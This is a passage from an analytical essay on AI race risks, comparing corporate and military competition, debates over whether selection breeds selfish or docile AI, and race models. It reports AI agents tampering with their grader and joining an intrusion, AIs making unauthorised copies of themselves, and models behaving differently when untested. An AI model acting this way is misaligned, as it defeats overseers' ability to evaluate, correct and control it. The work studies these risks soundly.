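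### Structural risk

Four years earlier, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already put a company and an army under the same heading. Their *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) criticised the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories draw attention to the person who took the last step before the harm, such as the engineer who made the error or the criminal who used the tool. They wanted analysts to look also at the incentives around that person because, they argued, in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently.

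Their civilian example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though people had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake under pressure from both the market and their own company. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

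The military example is a remark by Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence. He thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and their "machine speed" put it at a disadvantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see both cases as trading safety for performance under competition. But the evidence is again unequal, because Uber's engineers had disabled a safeguard, whereas Work was describing what might happen.

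Zwetsloot and Dafoe also stress that states, unlike companies, have no authority above them to change these incentives. This supports the view that military competition is the worst case. They think the main obstacle within a country is usually regulators' lack of money and expertise.

Structural risk also includes military dangers in which nobody loses oversight of an AI. If AI made it easier to find hidden missiles and submarines, a country might fear losing its ability to strike back and so escalate first in a crisis. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also uses "structural" for AI races, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant the term to cover more than the erosion of oversight.

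### Production and deterrence

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) tried to say more exactly what it means for a danger to lie in the structure. He describes processes that tend to continue no matter who carries out each step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one wanders off, the rest keep walking and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front.

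Critch's main example is the "production web". Companies that automate management gain an advantage over those that don't, and the most automated ones increasingly trade with each other because people slow them down. Eventually mining, construction, manufacturing and other firms can supply each other without any human input, and they use up resources that people need to live. In one version of the story companies automate managers first, in another they start with engineers, and in a third the banks automate too. The outcome is the same in each version because whichever company moves next faces the same competitive pressure to produce.

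Critics of the post asked why this would happen if each company's AI served its shareholders faithfully. Such a company could automate completely, keep up with its rivals and still pass the proceeds on to people. A possible answer is that faithful service takes time. A board may find regular meetings with its automated chief executive too slow and tell it to carry on alone, since rival boards are doing so. That would be a loss of oversight in the sense used here, but if the meetings were only a slight disadvantage, companies could keep them and still compete.

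Critch treats war as a separate process. In his "flash war", two countries build systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it is attacked. One system malfunctions and everyone dies, whether the machines retaliate automatically or people read the machines' output and have public instructions to retaliate. Petrov doubted his instruments and ignored protocol, so the version with people might end differently, but only if they are able and willing to disbelieve the machines.

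Critch puts wars and economies in the same broad category but sees wars as driven by deterrence and economies by pressure to produce. Slowing the economy down would do little about a hair-trigger threat of retaliation. He also thinks war could do its harm slowly. In his slow war scenario, both sides reluctantly build deadlier robots until nobody is left. He also imagines a "flash economy" in which automated organisations have deals with almost every major company within 150 days. These organisations broker nuclear disarmament early in the second year and send armed drones to visit some of the leaders who have to agree. By then a commercial race has produced military power, so the distinction between corporate and military races hardly matters.

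### A separate type for state weapons

Two years later Critch separated the state from the market much more sharply. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to society with a series of yes-or-no questions about the people who made the AI. If no single group is accountable, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. If one group is, further questions cover whether its members expected a large effect, expected harm, intended it, and were acting for a state. A yes to the last question leads to Type 6, state weaponisation.

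The production web reappears under Type 1, where firms that insist on human workers fall behind and mostly close or automate. The Flash Crash reappears there too, this time as an example of harm from many companies' algorithms with nobody clearly responsible, and it isn't compared to war. Under Type 6, Critch and Russell cover weaponised drones, mass killing and escalation, but they don't describe a race in which armies give up control to keep pace with each other. Most of their discussion is about whether AI could help countries negotiate.

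The taxonomy does recognize arms races. Its first question names a military, a company and a social movement as examples of a unified group. If one army builds a weapon and uses it to kill, the harm is plainly Type 6, the separate type for states. If several armies drift into a war that none of them wanted, the harm looks more like Type 1. Type 6 therefore separates deliberate harm from harm that nobody chose, and only partly separates soldiers from companies.

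Their questions also don't cover oversight. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that TASRA doesn't use the number of people involved in causing a catastrophe as a variable. A drone strike ordered by a general and one launched by a machine could therefore both fall under state weaponisation.

TASRA has also influenced other work, so counting the lists that agree is a poor test of opinion. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks compiled by researchers at MIT, uses TASRA as one of its sources, so agreement between the two would not be independent support for either.

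### When companies and states stop needing people

The lists so far describe armies as a danger mainly to their enemies or to everyone at once. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry more about how automated armies would affect the citizens of the countries that own them. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions can keep running while people lose influence over them.

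The usual competitive argument applies equally to firms and to countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation. The armed forces also matter because soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that harms the population they come from risks a coup. Machines that always obey would remove that check, even in a country at peace.

Kulveit and colleagues also point to causes other than competition. Rulers may prefer AI officials because they cost less in the long run, take no bribes and build no power base of their own. A government with no foreign rival would still have these reasons to automate. Competition has also not always worked against ordinary people. States that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. If that is right, military rivalry once helped give people influence, and it would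 stop doing so once armies no longer needed them.

In this account, corporate and military competition lead to the same harm, a gradual and possibly permanent loss of human influence. War plays almost no part in it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A large war is one of the more obvious possible interruptions, so this assumption may help explain why war plays so little part.

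The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is the most official of the lists, and its main headings cover races the least. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated members of its advisory panel. It groups the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, loss of control is classed as a malfunction. The systemic risks, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, are effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy. Because the report sorts risks by what goes wrong, a race that made several of them more likely would have no obvious category of its own.

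### How the lists compare

| List | Who competes | What gains ground | Main harm | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Companies and states | Performance at the expense of safety | Accidents, escalation, economic harms | Merged, but harder to govern |
| Critch | Companies and countries | Faster production, or threats of retaliation | Extinction | Separate process in a shared category |
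| Critch and Russell | Companies | Full automation | Loss of resources people need | Separate type, with no race described |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Companies and militaries | Faster AI under looser control | Flash war, or dependence on selfish AI | Separate at first, then merged |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms and states | Institutions that need fewer people | Gradual loss of human influence | Merged |
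| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No main heading | No main heading | Misuse, malfunctions, effects on jobs and autonomy | No main heading |

Published lists of AI-race risks differ in how far they keep companies and militaries apart. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives both the same cause, competitive pressure, but separates the harms, with war resulting from military competition and dependence from corporate competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe loosely follow the same pattern. Critch does the reverse in 2021, giving war and economic takeover different causes but having both end in extinction. Kulveit and colleagues merge both causes and harms. TASRA separates states mainly by intention, and the international report doesn't organise its risks by competition.

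The lists that do merge companies and militaries are not independent of one another either. Critch is an author of two of the six, *TASRA* cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and Kulveit and colleagues cite *TASRA*. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats one of the ideas behind structural risk as essentially the same as Critch's agent-agnostic process. It also warns that a category for risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Almost any harm has some incentive behind it, so finding both a car crash and an arms race in such a category is weak evidence that they work alike.

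According to several of the lists, an outside authority could regulate companies, while states would have to regulate themselves by agreement. This contrast weakens when states compete for companies, because a government that could hold its own companies to a common standard may hesitate if it fears losing them to another country. In one version of Critch's production web, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose significance. Critch and Russell make a similar point about existing privacy laws in Europe and California, which may only determine where harmful algorithms operate unless other places adopt the same laws.

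## Would competition breed selfish AI or obedient AI?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AIs may undergo natural selection, but not that it would make them selfish. Regulators who ban unsafe AI products and customers who cancel contracts help decide which systems people keep copying, and Boudry and Friederich argue that such choices can make selection favour docile AI.

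Their main objection is that Hendrycks switches between two senses of "natural selection". He needs only Lewontin's three conditions to show that selection will act on AI, and dogs bred by humans meet those conditions as fully as wild animals do. But his prediction of selfishness relies on what selection usually does in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Selfishness is common there because an urge to stay alive and gather resources helps almost any wild animal leave descendants. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions even when someone does choose which members reproduce, so the conditions alone don't imply selfishness.

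Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection, citing Godfrey-Smith's remark that it has no theoretical importance within biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but point out that it greatly affects which traits win, which is the subject of Hendrycks's conclusion. The argument for selfish AI therefore needs a further reason to think that human choices won't matter.

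### Degrees of Darwinism

Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He imagines a "Darwinian space" in which each dimension is one way a population can resemble the textbook case. One dimension is how closely copies resemble their originals, and another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is whether small changes to an individual make only small differences to its fitness, which lets a population improve gradually.

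Slime moulds are far from the textbook case of natural selection because they have no clear divide between generations. Empires are also far from it, since they grow at different rates but have nothing that clearly counts as offspring. Boudry and Friederich mention empires only in passing, but the example makes it harder to treat rival states as an evolving population.

AI development also differs from textbook natural selection. Developers borrow from rival firms, so lineages mix, and they can redesign a system from scratch, whereas animal lineages change only gradually. People also decide which variants to make and which to keep, with at least some idea of the consequences. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the decision about what to keep, since even random variation can produce tame results if a careful person does the selecting.

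One argument is that borrowing weakens natural selection. That is plausible for selection among whole lineages, but borrowing also helps a single practice, such as spot-checking, spread from firm to firm.

### Breeding for docility and breeding for war

Biologists usually count animals as domesticated when people control their reproduction. Animals that escape this control have gone feral. Boudry and Friederich regard today's AIs as domesticated by this standard, because people decide what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with slight variations and competing in the wild.

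Through domestication, breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. This process meets Lewontin's conditions throughout, yet the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think it adds nothing to say that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears, because the breeders' liking for floppy ears already explains the trait.

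Boudry and Friederich argue that if an army improves its AIs by keeping those that are most lethal or best at homing in on their targets, the AIs are still domesticated, because people control their reproduction. They warn that domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe, just as some fighting dogs, though bred by people, are a danger even to their owners.

The domestication argument is therefore most reassuring where buyers want a harmless product. If a chatbot bred to please customers causes serious harm, the breeding has usually failed. The argument is less reassuring for weapons bred to kill, because they are meant to harm somebody.

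Armies, however, want weapons that obey, so they have as much reason as banks to avoid buying selfish AI. Some weapons, such as drones that explode on their targets, even have to destroy themselves. The argument that buyers would select against selfish AI therefore holds up fairly well for armies, provided they can tell which weapons will obey. But obedient weapons would still endanger the people they are aimed at.

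Obedience is also different from oversight. A weapon may carry out its orders faithfully while nobody checks how it interprets them, and a commander who has learned to trust it has less reason to check. Hendrycks expects something similar in companies, where people will check AI output carefully at first, then stop for efficiency after months or years without needing to correct anything. On this view, successful domestication could speed up the loss of oversight. Boudry and Friederich have a good answer to the prediction that competition will breed selfish AI, but a much weaker one to the prediction that it will remove people from decisions.

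Their second military example goes beyond domestication. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined "Robotic Park", a robot factory inside ten thousand square miles of walled jungle, where an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier. Millions of robots fight for control of the factory, and the winners reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree that a contest like this, run for many generations, could well produce machines that seek dominance and resist being switched off. But it would be a strange way to make soldiers, because it rewards robots for surviving each other and not for following orders. An army that wanted usable soldiers would have to add a test of obedience, which would be domestication again.

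### Airliners and nuclear reactors

Buyers may want safe AI and still not get it if competition forces developers to cut corners. Boudry and Friederich answer this worry with the history of two other dangerous technologies. Flying has become much safer during decades of competition for market share. They credit better engineering and national and international regulation, but also passengers, who avoid airlines they think are unsafe. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

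Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents and waste, although critics had predicted that rival suppliers would rush to build cheap reactors and erode safety standards. Some analysts now think its safety rules are excessive. Boudry and Friederich also doubt that civilian nuclear power did much to spread nuclear weapons. Some countries used civilian help for weapons programmes early on, but others offered states peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building bombs.

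These histories show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. They don't show that competition made it safer, because both industries were heavily regulated. Even with regulation, the Boeing 737 MAX shows that racing a rival can cause safeguards to fail.

The comparisons with aviation and nuclear power also carry over poorly to weapons. Airline passengers choose the airline and bear the risk of a crash themselves. People who live near a reactor may not have chosen the risk, and they depend more on regulators. People under the flight path of an enemy's drone can't refuse to buy it, and any regulator works for the enemy. Applied to the military, the aviation argument would predict weapons that become steadily safer for the armies using them. The nuclear comparison is also about power stations, whereas states that bought nuclear weapons were paying for destructive power.

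Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways in which AI may be harder to make safe than aircraft or reactors. First, a reactor has a limited set of known failures, such as loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI can fail or be misused in too many ways to list beforehand. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with many uses will face many kinds of testing and regulation. Second, AI developers understand their systems less well than engineers understand reactors. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders succeeded for millennia without knowing about DNA, though some varieties of potato turned poisonous. This is a reasonable reply about selfishness, but an AI could harm people without being selfish, as a poisonous potato does.

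### How much withdrawal is enough

If people are to act as breeders, they have to remove enough of the systems they don't want. The invented population from the Price equation example gives an idea of how much is enough. In it, loosely overseen systems multiply by 1.2 each round while strictly overseen ones hold steady. Suppose that buyers or regulators now withdraw a share d of the loosely overseen systems each round. The growth factor of that group becomes:

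1.2 × (1 − d)

The group shrinks once this falls below 1, which happens when d passes one sixth, or about 17 percent.

If people withdraw 10 percent of the loosely overseen systems each round, those systems' share after twenty rounds is about 34 percent instead of 81, so the withdrawals slow its growth but don't stop it. If people withdraw 25 percent each round, the number of loosely overseen systems falls from ten to about one over the same period.

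The threshold rises with the advantage that loose oversight brings. For a growth factor g it is 1 − 1/g, which is a third when g is 1.5 and a half when g is 2. It also rises if people wrongly withdraw some strictly overseen systems. If g is 1.2 and they wrongly withdraw 5 percent of those systems each round, they have to withdraw about 21 percent of the loosely overseen ones to keep that group's share from growing.

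People also have to find the systems before they can withdraw them. If inspectors identify 40 percent of the loosely overseen systems each round, they must withdraw about 42 percent of those they find. If they identify only 15 percent, withdrawing all of them is not enough.

Many groups can withdraw a chatbot, including customers, insurers, courts and regulators, but only people on an army's own side, such as commanders, ministers or legislators, can withdraw its targeting software. They would probably act fast if a drone attacked its own troops, but might not act at all if nobody checked a drone's targets, as long as it helped them win. For an army, d could therefore be high for disobedience and close to zero for loose oversight. The enemy will also remove the drones it can hit, which favours drones that are hard to stop.

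Even where many people can withdraw a system, they may leave the work to each other. Lo and Zhao model a related problem, in which people can reward helpful AIs by restoring them after failures. It takes effort to tell which AIs are helpful, but people who make no effort also benefit from better-behaved AI. When everyone shares those benefits equally, selection favours people who don't make the effort. Even if those who do also get some private benefit, the habit survives only when enough others already have it. The same logic could make people less likely to withdraw bad systems, which would reduce d over time.

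### Deception and the charge of circularity

Hendrycks anticipated much of this criticism. In an appendix, he argues that artificial selection "does not easily thwart natural selection". One of his reasons is his claim that selfish AIs will outcompete docile ones, which is the point in dispute.

A stronger reason he gives is that people may come to depend on an AI before they discover what is wrong with it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and redesign it to be more secure. In the withdrawal example, dependence lowers d just when people most need it to be high. This could happen with a bank's software or an air-defence network, even if the AI were not selfish.

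Hendrycks also doubts that training can remove selfish traits from an AI that understands its situation, because such an AI can behave well whenever that helps it survive. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI would try to subvert its own domestication. But they object that an AI would have this motive only if it were already selfish, so the argument may be circular. They add that a truly Darwinian version would need AIs to become slightly more selfish in each generation without developers noticing and selecting against the change. They know of no good reason to expect that.

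The charge of circularity works against the idea that AIs would scheme their way to selfishness, but less well against a simpler process that doesn't require AIs to have goals. Suppose variants of a model differ, by accident, in how they behave when nobody is testing them. A developer who keeps every variant that passes the tests will keep some that misbehave elsewhere. If that misbehaviour also brings in more money, those variants will spread faster than the honest ones.

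Lo and Zhao find a similar effect in their model. When people judge AIs imperfectly, a penalty for bad behaviour produces real compliance only within a certain range. If the penalty is too weak, AIs do better by ignoring it, and if it is too strong, they do better by seeming to comply or by evading control. Raising the penalty without improving poor tests is therefore risky.

There is recent evidence that AIs will interfere with the tests used to evaluate them. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had bred the agents for selfishness over many generations, so this was not the gradual Darwinian process that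 Boudry and Friederich ask Hendrycks to demonstrate. But domestication depends on breeders being able to see which traits they are selecting, and these agents were interfering with their own evaluation.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This resembles the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

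Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, reviews the examples given by Müller and his co-authors. Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, has produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, that nobody designed. It is an ecosystem, but one confined to a sandbox. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an AI system that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that work best. Müller and his co-authors think it is moving towards an ecosystem, while Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the coding tests that decide which versions reproduce.

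The three authors think that the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which hardly affect whether people can control them. Developers will select AIs for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets people control animals. Boudry replies that chess programs became far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only make chess moves. The OpenAI agents show that more general abilities can be used against a test.

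The objection has more force for armies than for chess. An army may want drones that keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio link, but it may be unable to recall a drone that doesn't need the link. The army would then be selecting directly for a trait that reduces control, even if the drone never disobeys an order it receives.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify an AI whose developer has published its weights, so many people with different aims shape what spreads. Boudry replies that domestication has usually worked this way. Thousands of farmers, choosing separately, produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and their varied tastes made it less likely that everything would evolve in one direction. This is a good answer for consumers, whose tastes do vary, but a weaker one for rival armies, which are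 trying to beat each other at much the same things.

The exchange comes closest to military use when Boudry quotes the PNAS paper's remark that "adversaries select for offensive capability" even if the original developer selected for docility. He accepts this, but says that people who breed AIs for attack are still breeders, and that the harm comes from their intentions, much as the harm from cigarettes comes from tobacco companies' pursuit of profit. This is enough to defend his claim about blind selection, but he also concedes that competition between hostile breeders can produce dangerous AI, which is most of what a critic of military racing needs to show.

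Boudry then published a shorter version of his case as a comment in PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*. They appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find.

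A calculation supports the second argument and suggests that it matters more for armies than for companies. A weapon with a 1 percent chance of disastrous failure per use would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 exercises without a failure. A company that has watched three million conversations without a disaster can be about 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million. Most weapons get far fewer trials than a popular chatbot, and exercises may not resemble war. An army that wants obedient weapons could therefore have too little evidence to select them.

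In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits, without knowing anything about genetics. He grants that this carries some risk. But a breeder whose dog turns vicious usually loses one dog, so the comparison gives little guidance about failures that happen once and can't be undone. Boudry is more persuasive on the precautionary principle, since precaution can do harm too. Opposition to nuclear energy, for example, prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose air pollution killed tens of thousands of people.

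Neither of Boudry's two essays discusses armies as breeders of AI, and Boudry and Friederich's reply doesn't mention military use. The few lines in their original paper are still the fullest treatment of the subject in this debate.

### If AIs went feral

Boudry and his critics agree that uncontrolled self-replicating AIs would be dangerous, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing them. They disagree about how close this danger is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. Such copying could start an evolutionary process, even though it did not result from one.

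Attempts to wipe out feral AIs might also make them hardier, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks the likely result is a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He expects obedient AIs to help hunt down the feral ones.

The biology of feral animals leaves both possibilities open. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, domestication can make organisms worse at surviving without people, but some survive anyway. A reader of Boudry's first essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them and remain friendlier than wolves. If feral AIs also keep such traits, their behavior will depend heavily on who bred them. An escaped customer-service agent would start out polite, while an escaped weapon would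 start out with the traits that made it good at killing and hard to stop.

An AI might also take over its own breeding. Boudry and Friederich think it would choose its improvements deliberately, so blind selection still wouldn't apply. But deliberate choice can go wrong too. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares ordinary selection with a process in which agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. The second process adapts faster when learning works well enough. But if the test measures the wrong thing, generating more variants only leads the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, even as their scores improve.

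The proposed safeguards are easier to imagine for companies than for rival states. The three PNAS authors want AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian research institute. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) makes the more practical suggestion that developers keep records of each system's lineage and not release agents that can acquire computing power or deploy themselves without supervision. Hostile armed forces have no shared government to require this, and each would have reason to keep its lineage records secret.

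### AIs that take sides

Philosophers also dispute whether selection would produce AIs that care about some people more than others. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider how humanity might survive extremely powerful AI. One possibility is that the AIs' goals give them no reason to destroy us. But they argue that even if some AIs are indifferent to humanity, there will be "strong selection pressure" to design AIs that are not (quoted in Svarc, *Defending Alignment*). They expect people to want AI workers that promote the welfare of some humans over others, and think this will bring AIs into conflict with people.

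Svarc accepts that buyers may not want indifferent AIs but denies that this leads to disaster. States also favour their own people and fight each other, but it doesn't follow that they will destroy humanity. If economic incentives shape what AIs care about, the incentive to build AIs with no wish to destroy humanity should be much stronger, because hardly any buyer wants humanity destroyed.

This is a good reply to the claim about destruction, and it fits what Boudry and Friederich say about domestication. But it doesn't refute the earlier step, which armies illustrate most clearly. An army wants an AI that protects its own side and harms the other. Two armies could each get the AI they wanted and still fight a war disastrous for both. *AI Survival Stories* doesn't pursue this, since it declines to compare military weapons with other routes to destruction.

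Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't return to selection pressures in their reply to Svarc, but they question the comparison between AIs and states. States keep the peace partly because each can hurt the others, whereas people may be unable to deter AIs far more powerful than themselves. They also suggest that AIs may live in hostile conditions, with people constantly destroying them and replacing them with better models, and that this would make any desire for self-preservation more dangerous. A breeder who withdraws a quarter of a population every round creates much the same conditions. Any AIs that wanted to survive would then gain more from hiding it, though this wouldn't matter for AIs with no such wish.

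## Do states have more reason than companies to accept the risk of losing control?

Hendrycks uses nearly the same calculation in both of his 2023 papers to explain why military leaders might knowingly risk catastrophe. In the earlier paper, leaders at war see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, but they are certain to lose the war if they hold back while the enemy goes ahead. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, they face a 10 percent chance of human extinction, either from runaway weapons or from a pathogen that escapes from automated bioweapons research, and a 99 percent chance of defeat if they hold back. Hendrycks concludes in both papers that rational leaders may take the gamble, because people at war often see it as a fight for survival.

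Leaders who saw defeat as only a setback would be foolish to risk extinction to avoid it, so the argument depends on how bad leaders think defeat is compared with extinction. Neither paper gives a figure for this, but the percentages imply one.

### How bad defeat would have to be

Let D be the cost of defeat and E the cost of extinction, each compared with winning safely. Holding back costs 0.99 × D on average. If automation guarantees victory unless it ends in extinction, automating costs 0.10 × E. A leader who wants the smaller average loss automates when:

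0.99 × D > 0.10 × E

Defeat must therefore be more than about a tenth as bad as the end of humanity (D > ≈0.10 E).

Automation is unlikely to guarantee victory, because the enemy is automating too. If the automated army has a 50 percent chance of losing, the expected harm from automating is 0.10 × E + 0.90 × 0.50 × D, and the threshold rises to about 0.19 E. If the chance of losing is 80 percent, the threshold is about 0.37 E.

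The calculation also assumes there is a war. Suppose a country at peace sees a 20 percent chance of war, and that automating its weapons doesn't change that chance but carries the same 10 percent danger whether or not war comes. Defeat must then be about half as bad as extinction to justify automating, even if automation guarantees victory. If automation gives only even odds of victory, defeat must be about 93 percent as bad. The argument is therefore much weaker for an army preparing for a war that may never happen, as armies usually are, than for one that is already losing.

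### Do leaders think defeat is that bad?

Some people have spoken as if states had more reason than companies to accept this risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which taken literally means that D is greater than E. They fear that leaders in an AI race could face a similar choice between losing and risking everyone's death.

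They also give an example that points the other way. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, set the highest acceptable risk at about three in a million. The 10 percent in Hendrycks's calculation is more than 30,000 times as high. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Compton as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The quotation comes from a 1959 magazine article, so it is weaker evidence of how he weighed the choice while the Nazis might still have won.

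Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that a state could rationally decide differently from Compton. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. If it doesn't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. They treat these two outcomes as equally bad for the United States, so it builds. But if Chinese superintelligence also had a 10 percent chance of escaping control, the same decision would require domination to be at least 44 percent as bad as extinction. Their example, like Hendrycks's, is persuasive largely because it treats defeat as close to death.

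For most citizens, military defeat is usually less bad than extinction. Most Germans and Japanese survived total defeat in 1945, and their countries recovered. But a dictator who expects the victors to hang him, and who cares about nobody else, loses about as much from defeat as from extinction. Leaders are therefore most tempted to risk losing control of AI when they have much more to lose from defeat than their population does.

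### The same calculation for a company

For a company, the equivalent of defeat is bankruptcy. Suppose we value each of the world's 8 billion people at only $100,000, a small fraction of what American regulators use. Extinction would then cost $800 trillion, and a 10 percent risk of it would have an expected cost of $80 trillion, far more than any company is worth. A company that counted everyone's lives would therefore choose bankruptcy over taking that risk.

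A company that counts only its own profits would reach the opposite conclusion. Its owners can lose everything they invested, and no more, whether the company goes bankrupt or humanity dies out, so the company would much prefer a 10 percent chance of extinction to a 99 percent chance of bankruptcy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* counts losses this way in a model discussed below, where a disaster's only effect is to end both firms' profits permanently.

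A purely profit-seeking company has more reason to risk losing control than a state that cares about its citizens, because the company bears so little of the resulting harm. Such a state accepts the risk only if it thinks defeat would be terrible.

The people who run companies also want to live, but they may still go ahead because they doubt the danger. If a chief executive puts the chance of extinction at one in 10,000, the threshold in the example falls from $80 trillion to about $80 billion, and some AI companies are worth more than that. They may also go ahead because they expect a rival to build the same system anyway, and staying out makes nobody safer if the danger is the same whoever builds it.

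Both reasons apply equally to generals, who may trust a weapon more than they should and may expect the enemy to build it regardless. States could differ from companies in how bad they think defeat would be, and race models include a term for this.

### A race between teams without names

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

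A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the ratio of D to E from the earlier calculation, since both measure how bad it is to lose to a rival compared with losing everything.

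Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount. Each unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, because either team's AI would be safe with probability s. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

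s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. A higher µ makes the race safer, because ability then matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas for the other cases are longer, but with µ set to 1 they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
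|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely in every column. More teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Extra teams can then reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

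More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's parameters. With low enmity, full information can be safer, as the table shows. But with two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ increased to 2, the chance of disaster is 42 percent under full information and 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability.

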